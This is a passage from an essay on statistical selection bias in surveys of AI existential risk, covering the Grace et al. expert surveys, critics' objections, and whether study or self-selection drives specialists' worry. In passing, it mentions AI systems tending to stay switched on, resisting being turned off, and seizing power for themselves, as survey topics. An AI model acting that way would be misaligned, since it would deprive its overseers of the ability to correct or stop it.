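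### Taking the two figures from different groups

People often compare AI specialists' estimate of AI risk with another group's estimate of nuclear risk. This can make AI look like the greater risk even if neither group thinks it is. Suppose a group of AI specialists, worried about catastrophe in general, gives both AI and nuclear war 5%, while a panel of ordinary forecasters gives both 0.5%. A table that takes its AI figure from the specialists and its nuclear figure from the panel will show an AI catastrophe as ten times as likely as a nuclear one.

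When two answers share a bias, comparing them cancels it only if both come from the same people. For example, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, linked a Norwegian pandemic survey to administrative records covering the whole population. Among people who took part, employment fell from 65% before the March 2020 lockdown to 58% after it. Both figures were roughly eight points too high, because people with jobs were more likely to answer, but the seven-point fall matched the true one. An analyst who compared the 58% with the true pre-lockdown rate of 57% would have concluded that employment had barely changed.

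The error can also lower AI's rank. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament rated extinction from AI much more likely than extinction from nuclear weapons, but their 0.38% for AI would rank second if compared with the nuclear specialists' 0.55% for nuclear weapons.

It is reasonable to ask specialists only about the risk they know best, because this avoids comparing informed estimates with uninformed ones. Nuclear specialists, like AI risk researchers, may have chosen a field that worries them, but this self-selection cancels out only if it is equally strong in both fields. A person might study nuclear weapons out of interest in diplomacy, military history or physics without expecting a war to kill everyone. There are fewer such reasons to study AI extinction risk. A better design asks both groups about both risks, so that readers can compare the gap between the two estimates within each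 group.

### What reweighting can correct

Pollsters usually deal with a skewed sample by reweighting it. If women are half of the population and a third of the respondents, they give each woman's answer more weight so that the proportions match. This works when, within each category, the people who answered have the same opinions as those who did not.

Weighting a risk survey by sex and employer could easily fail to correct its skew. If worried people are five times likelier to answer than others, among both men and women and in both universities and companies, the weighted sample will still have almost the same excess of worried people. The surveyor would need to weight by worry itself, but that requires knowing what share of the population is worried, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

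The Norwegian records show that reweighting can leave most of a survey's bias in place and make some of it worse. Dutz and colleagues weighted the answers by age, sex, immigration status and years of schooling, all of which predicted who took part. Among people offered the largest incentive to take part, the unweighted survey overstated job losses by 2.1 percentage points and the reweighted one by 4.6.

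Reweighting also cannot add people whom the sampling frame left out, such as those who would never have gone to a conference on catastrophe.

### Worst-case bounds and tipping points

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about the people who did not answer. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies them to a summer 2024 presidential poll with a 1.4% response rate. The conventional method gave Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other 98.6% of voters, the result is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

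For a median, the bounds depend sharply on whether most people answered. If 80% reply, the population median lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the replies, because the missing fifth could all be at the bottom or all at the top. If fewer than half reply, the missing answers could put the median anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the bounds don't determine any order of risks.

A high response rate can still rule out some explanations for a ranking. In the first imaginary population, the worried people are 20% of everyone invited. If more than 40% of those invited reply, the worried people make up less than half of the sample even if all of them reply, so non-response alone could not have put AI first.

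A low response rate does not prove that a result is biased. *Against All Odds* points out that an average is unbiased if people's answers are uncorrelated with their chance of responding. Two older reviews found that response rates were a poor guide to the amount of bias, but a 2018 review of 69 papers found more bias at lower response rates.

A tipping-point calculation is more useful than the worst case because it shows how different non-respondents would have to be to overturn the result. For an order of risks, it helps to count how many respondents put AI above nuclear war. Suppose that 60% do, and that 15% of those invited replied. The majority disappears in the full population if people who rank AI higher were more than 1.5 times as likely to answer as those who don't, since 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Equivalently, it disappears if fewer than about 48% of non-respondents rank AI higher.

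Dominitz and Manski show that a small difference between respondents and non-respondents can put the order in doubt. When they assume that non-respondents were 0 to 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents, his share becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, and his lead is no longer secure.

A 60% majority is fragile because a response ratio above 1.5 could reverse it, and vaccination and volunteering both produced higher ratios. A 90% majority would survive any ratio below 9, which is more than twice the highest in the Pew poll. But a tipping point is only the amount of selection needed to reverse a majority, so researchers still have to measure how much selection there was.

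Varying the reward for answering can test whether selection affects the order of risks. Statistics Norway offered randomly chosen groups different chances of winning a prepaid credit card. The groups' answers should have matched if opinion and circumstances had no effect on who took part, but 10.4% of respondents in the high-incentive group had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 7.5% of those offered nothing. A risk survey could vary its reward in the same way and check whether the gap between the estimates for AI and nuclear war changes. If both estimates rose by the same amount, general concern would be the more likely explanation. A change in the gap would be direct evidence that selection affects AI's lead.

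Surveyors can also compare people who answer at once with people who answer only after reminders. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) develops a correction that uses repeated requests and needs data only from people who eventually respond. The Norwegian results suggest caution with such comparisons, because larger incentives and reminder emails changed the mix of respondents in opposite directions. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. In a survey on AI risk, some researchers might decline because they think the topic is silly, while others miss the email because a spam filter caught it. Reminders mostly bring in researchers who missed the invitation, so even if late replies look like early ones, the researchers who declined may hold different views.

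## Do worried researchers answer AI surveys more often?

Nobody has directly measured how much more likely worried researchers are to answer a survey about AI. The closest evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are the latest published. In October 2025, Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where she also answered the survey's critics.

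### The 2023 survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

The team took several precautions against non-response bias. They wrote to each author individually, described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, an offer of $50 substantially raised the response rate, so they offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders.

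All respondents received one question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The team then gave each person one of three further questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to existential catastrophe as defined at the start.

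| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

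People asked about a catastrophe from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, twice the median among those asked about a catastrophe from AI advances in general. This is odd because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Selection is unlikely to explain the difference because the team assigned the questions at random, so the wording alone seems able to double the median.

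### The critics' objections

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several objections soon after the results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day surpass people at everything. Only the question in the first row of the table required that assumption, and the medians for the other three were as high or higher.

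Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Both men objected to the wording, but Dietterich's refusal is also a small example of non-response bias, since a sceptic left the sample because of his opinion. Van Erven's answers stayed in, so the survey did not lose every sceptic.

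Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also noted that the team had left out the main AI ethics conferences. That omission is a fault in the sampling frame, so payments and reminders cannot correct it. In 2023 the team expanded from two venues to six and got similar answers, but all six publish mainly technical work, so the results provide little evidence of how ethicists would have answered.

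Other critics pointed to funding and affiliations. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which promote effective altruism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the industry and its regulation. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She later added that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder, and that much of the survey money went to respondents to reduce bias.

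That is a reasonable answer to the charge that AI Impacts slanted the results, but the ties could still affect who responds if people recognise the names on the invitation. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including some with no logo, and the logos all drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment. A logo could also skew the sample without changing the response rate, for example by attracting ten worried people and putting off ten sceptics. To rule this out, she would need to compare the answers as well as the rates.

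AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 15% response rate is respectable by that standard. But 85% of the researchers did not respond, so the results could still be as biased as those of a typical survey.

### Who left, and who never opened the survey

Another suspicion was that unworried people quit when they reached the questions on extinction. But in 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace worked out the worst case, in which the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the later extinction question. The true medians would then lie at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and the answers at both are still 5%.

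The 2022 survey is a useful comparison because only 73% of its respondents finished. If those who dropped out had been mostly unworried, the 2022 estimates should have been higher than those of 2023. This was true of the general question, where the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But for the two extinction questions that appeared in both surveys, the medians stayed the same and the means hardly changed. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, so dropout is only one possible reason for the fall.

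Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but answered no questions. Among those who answered, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If all 492 would have given a lower probability, that share would fall to 49% and the median to just under 5%. This assumption is very pessimistic about selection bias, since these people could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

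The larger group is the roughly 15,200 researchers, 82% of those with working addresses, who never opened the survey. Completion rates are only indirect evidence about them. Grace argues that if the subject put many people off, more of them would have quit when they reached it. The argument has some force, but someone ten minutes into the survey has $50 to gain by putting up with questions that seem silly.

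In 2024 Grace invited people who declined the survey to explain why through a link, and only twelve did. Two of them declined because they wanted to prevent effects they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says this might suggest that about 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, but she doubts the share is that high and expects the effect to be small in any case.

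Suppose 10% of non-respondents to the 2023 survey skipped it because they thought the risk was below 5%, and the rest would have answered like the respondents. Then 53% of all the researchers would give at least 5%, and the median would not change. If one in six non-respondents had skipped it for that reason, as in the group of twelve, just under half of all the researchers would give at least 5%, and the median would fall below 5%. A group of twelve is far too small to distinguish 10% from one in six.

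### Worry without much thought

Grace puts more weight on how little most respondents had thought about the subject. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the team illustrated with "this has been a particular interest of mine". She treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety specialists. Even if everyone in that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents did too, so specialists alone cannot have produced the 5% median.

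The next answer down was "a lot", meaning the respondent had thought enough to have their own views. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count 1,113 people who chose one of these top two answers, about four in ten respondents. A researcher with settled views on superhuman machines could well be more willing than most to fill in a survey on the future of AI, even without being a specialist or a campaigner.

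People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it only a little or very little. One table in the preprint has 71% of the high-thought group putting an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Another table gives the same group a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% answered above 10%, so the 71% is best ignored.

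Grace's main evidence is that people who had thought little about the topic also gave a median of 5%. She argues that someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. If this group's median matches everyone else's, highly concerned people cannot be responsible for the headline figure.

This is good evidence against the idea that activists flooded the survey, but weaker evidence against a milder selection effect, because people can worry about AI without having thought much about it. Half of the respondents who had thought little about the subject still gave a one-in-twenty chance or more of something like human extinction. The survey went out in October 2023, a few months after two widely publicised open letters on the dangers of AI, and a researcher could have become uneasy from the headlines alone. Within this group, the uneasy may still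 have been readier to answer than those who thought the whole subject was hype.

Surveys could also attract worried researchers indirectly, by attracting those who believe AI will be powerful. An email about "the future of AI progress" should appeal most to people who expect a lot of progress. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such people worry more about extreme outcomes. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. A vague invitation would not prevent this kind of selection. The selection would also widen AI's lead over nuclear war, because it would raise estimates of AI risk without much changing estimates of nuclear risk.

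### How strong the selection would have to be

On the general question, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more and 42% answered less. If people in the first group were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as people in the second (0.58 / 0.42), the population median is below 5%. That is a modest selection effect, smaller than the one behind the Facebook survey's vaccination figure.

If the median fell just below 5%, to 4% for example, nearly everything people say about the survey would still hold. The response ratio that would bring the median down to, say, 1% matters more.

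In the preprint, the median answer to the plain question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so that range almost certainly ran from 1% to 20%, which means a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. If researchers with estimates above 1% were three times as likely to respond to the survey as the rest, the two groups would be about the same size in the population, and the median would be roughly 1%.

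For the question limited to the next 100 years, the range was 19.9 points, which suggests it ran from 0.1% to 20%. By the same reasoning, a response ratio of 3 would reduce the median from 5% to about 0.1%. This roughly fiftyfold change is possible because the lower part of the distribution is so spread out.

A ratio of 3 is high, but the telephone poll discussed earlier found similar ratios for volunteering and for contacting a public official. Those traits are closely related to answering a survey, however, because people who give their time to charities and officials also tend to give it to pollsters. Worry about AI is less closely related to opening an email that doesn't mention it. A ratio between 1 and 2 seems more plausible, which would leave the median between 1% and 5%.

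Grace and colleagues report that when Baobao Zhang and others surveyed authors from two of the same conferences in 2019, 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted (20%) took part. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Grace's surveys found a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so a change of opinion over time doesn't obviously explain the gap. It might come from selection, or from differences in how the two teams ran their surveys.

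Comparing the paid and unpaid groups' estimates in the 2023 pilot could have provided a direct test, but the team later offered the reward to the unpaid group too, which blurred the comparison. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 in future and measuring the effect.

### Differences by gender, workplace and region

AI Impacts did measure some differences in who responded. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not, and compared each group's response with the average for everyone invited:

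| Group | Response relative to average | How the group's opinions differed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Same 5% median on extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | Little difference by seniority |
| People in Asia | 84% | Higher median on extinction: 10%, against 5% in North America and Europe |

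The last row gives the opinions of people who took their first degree in Asia. They also expected machines to surpass people at every task 11 years sooner than others did. Giving this group its full weight would therefore raise the risk estimate slightly. Giving women their full weight would probably reduce the number of very high answers, but only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so the correction would replace three or four men with women in every hundred respondents. Mitchell was right that less established people were more likely to reply, though this seems to have made little difference to the risk estimates.

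Men were about 1.6 times as likely to answer as women, and the gap between academics and industry researchers was at least as large, with academics answering more often. Response ratios above 1.4 therefore did occur in this survey. The ratio between worried and unworried researchers could be larger or smaller than these, since the team could not look up how worried people were on their web pages.

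### A larger survey with a lower response rate

O'Donovan's team at University College London wanted to learn what AI researchers worry about without asking them for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints, sent two reminders and paid nobody. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. The analysed responses come from about 4% of those invited, and Grace uses this figure to compare the two surveys.

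The team first published results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The finding that drew attention was that only 3% of the researchers named existential risk when asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and the effect on jobs at 7%. The coders counted some related answers separately, including 4% about alignment and control and 1% about human disempowerment. Adding every category that might involve very powerful or uncontrolled AI brings the total to 12% at most.

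Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answered the question in her title with "our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data, because people who worry more about something else may still worry about an existential threat. The respondents to Grace's survey had similar priorities. When she and her colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh of eleven when the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. The same researchers still gave extinction or something like it a median probability of at least 5%.

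O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of framing risk. Grace objects to the other survey's lower response rate, the lack of reported efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, the unclear method of choosing whom to invite, and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys. The 2026 paper addresses some of these objections by naming the subject categories and dates used to compile the list of authors, and by explaining that the team analysed only people who had ticked the consent form. But it concedes that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, and it does not compare respondents with non-respondents.

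The two surveys drew on overlapping groups of researchers less than a year apart. The one that offered payment had a 15% response rate, and the unpaid one had 4%. A shared question about extinction would have shown whether the estimate changes as the response rate falls, but the surveys did not include one.

### Surveys of a single risk

Neither team asked how likely other risks were. Even if all 18,459 researchers had answered Grace's survey and the median estimate for AI had still been 5%, nobody would know whether they ranked AI first, because they might have given nuclear war 10% or 0.1%.

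A 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers came closest to a comparison. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of its 327 respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The statement used nuclear war to indicate how bad the catastrophe would be and did not cover how likely such a war is. A survey like Grace's could fill much of this gap by adding one question about the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction or something similarly permanent, with the same wording and time limit as the question about AI.

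## Does study cause the worry, or worry cause the study?

In the large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. People who specialise in AI safety usually give much higher figures. The difference has three common explanations.

The selection explanation, described earlier, is that people who already worry about AI take up the work. The learning explanation is that specialists began with ordinary opinions and became worried by studying the arguments. The community explanation, which puts less weight on how people entered the field, is that their estimates stay alike because they work among colleagues who share a view, defer to the same few thinkers and depend on the same funders.

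Each explanation predicts that specialists will be more worried than other people, so a survey that finds this cannot choose between them. They disagree about other things:

| Explanation | What specialists believed beforehand | What happens to outsiders who study the arguments | What specialists' estimates vary with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | They were already worried | Most keep their old opinion | Temperament and prior outlook |
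| Learning | Much the same as other people | Most become worried | How much they know |
| Community | Could be anything | They become worried if they also join the group | Employer, city and social circle |

Selection and learning are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because a person can read an argument, become worried and then change career. Suppose 1,000 people read a book about AI risk. In one case, 900 finish it worried and 50 of those go into AI safety. In another, only 50 finish it worried, and all 50 go into AI safety. The field gains 50 worried specialists either way, and all 50 can truthfully say the arguments persuaded them. But the book persuaded 90% of its readers in the first case and 5% in the second. To learn how convincing the arguments are, an outsider also needs to hear from the other 950 readers.

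This sorting also affects the forecasters who remain. If those who come to think the risk is high move into AI safety, the rest will be more sceptical on average than the original group, even if none of them changed their mind.

### The philosophy of religion comparison

Critics of the high estimates often compare AI safety to the philosophy of religion. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, and most other philosophers do not.
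2. Philosophers of religion know the arguments about God's existence better than other philosophers do.
3. Few outsiders treat the specialists' majority as strong evidence for God, because belief probably led many of them to the subject.
4. AI safety researchers are in the same position. They know the arguments about AI risk best, and worry probably led many of them to the subject.
5. Outsiders should therefore not treat their high estimates as strong evidence either.

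The first premise is well supported. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites an earlier survey in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. By the odds formula for skewed samples, selection alone could produce that gap if theists were about 20 times as likely as non-theists to take up the subject.

De Cruz's own survey supports the third premise. She recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and several blogs, and analysed 139 responses. When she asked why they had specialised, 43.9% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience. Only ten people said they wanted to defend or spread their views. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to non-belief, and thirteen the other way. If study had produced the theist majority, we would expect far more people to have gained belief than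 lost it. The true number of losses may be higher, because students who lost their faith and then dropped the subject would not be in her sample.

The fourth premise is the weak one. Parents raise children in a religion, but very few people grew up in a household that feared superintelligence. Someone who now works on AI safety must have come across the idea and found it plausible, so argument could more easily have played a part. De Cruz's question about past beliefs would be worth asking AI safety researchers.

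A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *no one in the industry seems to think they are writing their own death warrant* compared people who have always worked on alignment to theologians who believe in God, but argued that someone who moved from making AI more capable to making it safe would be evidence that technical insight leads to worry. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio roughly fit, since both spent decades improving neural networks before they warned that AI could endanger humanity. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, remains a sceptic. Famous converts are also easier to notice than engineers who heard the arguments and carried on as before, since nobody keeps a list of those engineers.

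A more general reply is that specialists in every field select themselves. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* gives the example of string theorists, who know more about string theory than anyone else but would probably not have entered the field unless they thought it was true. On this view, the best-informed opinions tend to be the most biased by selection. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* still defends listening to the specialists on religion. It argues that people who cite the atheist majority among philosophers as expert opinion have picked the wrong experts. It grants that selection partly explains why most of the specialists are theists, but points out that some of them came to believe through study.

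Both sides can be right, because a group can know more than anyone else and still be a biased sample. Self-selection makes a count of the specialists' opinions less informative without making their arguments worse. How much this matters depends on whether outsiders can check the arguments. Evolutionary biologists are self-selected too, but a sceptic can look at fossils and genomes. AI safety researchers can run experiments on existing systems, but nobody can observe the later steps to human extinction, which are also the steps that sceptics find hardest to accept.

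### Does familiarity go with concern?

Severin Field tested the learning explanation most directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics and 9% from safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work.

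Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). Similarly, only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

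Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. His data fit that explanation, but they fit the selection explanation equally well, because someone who thinks the subject is silly has no reason to learn its vocabulary. The correlation is also weak, at −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that 5% may come from the ten or so safety researchers, who knew the terms and were by far the most worried group.

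Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence because the respondents did not choose what to read. He randomly assigned each person one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced AI or other dangerous technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. People then rated the statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the contrasting passages had similar effects. That counts against a strong version of the learning explanation, in which the arguments persuade most people who encounter them. But the reading took under five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

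### An hour with a persuasive speaker

A longer encounter had a clearer effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation known for very pessimistic views on AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

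The question was close to one in the large survey of AI researchers, who gave a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard attendees gave a mean of 50.5% before Soares spoke. They had chosen to attend an event about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die, and self-selection is the most obvious reason for the gap. The wording may have contributed, since the Harvard attendees were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, as may the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

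By the end, the median had risen from 50% to 70%, and the mean had risen by about six points, to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because attendees chose among seven ranges, and the reported medians are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. If the newcomers raised their estimates because they were learning arguments the others already knew, the experienced attendees should have arrived with higher estimates, but prior familiarity had no significant correlation with the starting estimates. By the end of the evening, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more.

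A first encounter may raise people's estimates, and the effect may then fade as they hear objections or forget. Selection could also hide a real effect of learning. A newcomer probably needed to be alarmed already to attend such a talk, while someone who knew the subject might have come out of professional interest. The two groups could then have given similar estimates before the talk even if knowledge and worry are correlated outside that audience. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may also have felt some social pressure to raise their answers after the talk. A control group that heard a talk on another subject, and a second survey a few months later, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

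### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. Eight weeks should be enough time to learn the arguments, even if an hour is not. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptical about existential risk from AI. The other eleven were domain experts concerned about it, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

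They read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly converged:

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
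| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate fell from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times, and many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who studies the case for AI risk properly will come to share the specialists' worry. One commenter on the project objected that the organisers had picked these superforecasters for their scepticism. Failing to convince a group chosen for disagreeing is much weaker evidence than failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters. One of the two sceptical domain experts replied that the result was still informative, because the selection guaranteed only that the sceptics would start with low estimates of the risk. A few weeks of serious engagement could have exposed gaps in their thinking and raised those estimates.

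The same result is awkward for the concerned side's critics, because neither side found the other's case compelling. The concerned participants also spent weeks hearing the best objections a group of accomplished forecasters could produce, and they lowered their estimates by only five points.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The two groups gave similar chances (40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics) that AI would cause some severe harm over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery.

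Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between sceptical and concerned participants to outlooks that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted for forecasting anything. If people had these habits of mind before they heard about AI risk, the habits would help determine who finds the field convincing enough to join. That would support the selection explanation, though the selection would be for a style of reasoning rather than a fear of AI. Selecting for this style could raise estimates for AI more than for nuclear war, as with the LessWrong forecaster who listened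 only to people at ease with weird futures.

The community explanation also had some support. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds.

### A community that polls itself

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small, invitation-only Summit on Existential Security for leaders in the field. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and nobody gave less than 5%. The question covered every cause and did not mention AI, though the comments suggest many people had AI in mind. Several also said that losing control need not be a catastrophe if AI systems kept human values, and one put the chance of extinction itself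 below 10%.

The organisers warned that people who work on existential risk have usually already concluded that it deserves their attention. One critic of the results went further, saying the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the cluster's most prominent members, polled them, and then presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented roughly 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. One organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views, but replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading any.

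In the critic's sharpest example, respondents were asked where the field should put more effort. Of the 59, 43 chose scenarios in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power, a danger stressed in several widely read memos. Respondents leaned slightly against more work on AI systems seizing power for themselves. People who simply wanted to protect the field's traditional subject would be unlikely to answer this way, but people who follow the community's current discussions might.

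Differences between employers also suggest that something other than knowledge affects people's estimates of AI risk. In May 2021, a MIRI employee sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The mean was 80% among respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 28% among those who named another employer. All of them presumably knew the main arguments. MIRI may have made its staff more pessimistic or attracted people who were already pessimistic.

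Another survey from the same period covered many of the same organisations and found a median of only 10%, even though its question also counted the deliberate misuse of AI. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, one worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the other survey. This difference in who responded may explain part of the gap between the medians.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks selection affects the arguments as well as the people. A small, clever community has spent years developing the case for AI risk, and no comparable group has done the same for the case against. A neuroscientist or engineer who finds the idea implausible goes back to their own work. If someone presses them, they give a half-formed objection that a specialist has heard before and can answer. The specialist can win every one of these conversations even if the objections, fully developed and combined,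 would be stronger than the case for worry.

Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this imbalance to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber its full-time opponents. The forecaster adds that defenders of evolution once had a similar advantage over creationists, and they were right. An imbalance in effort is therefore a reason to distrust the impression that one side always wins the argument, but not a reason to think that side is wrong. Sempere also finds it suspicious that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety organisations are based. He thinks people cut off from their usual surroundings are easier to persuade of many beliefs, true or false. He made these arguments against estimates that put the probability of doom at 80% or more, and his own estimate was still around 10%.

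Money could have a similar effect. Critics argue that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. Defenders reply that few people would go into AI safety to get rich, that AI companies have a much larger financial interest in playing down the risk, and that the same charge would apply to anyone paid to study nuclear war or climate change. If the last reply is right, the incentive, like general concern, would not change the order in which risks are ranked.

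### Criticism from inside the field

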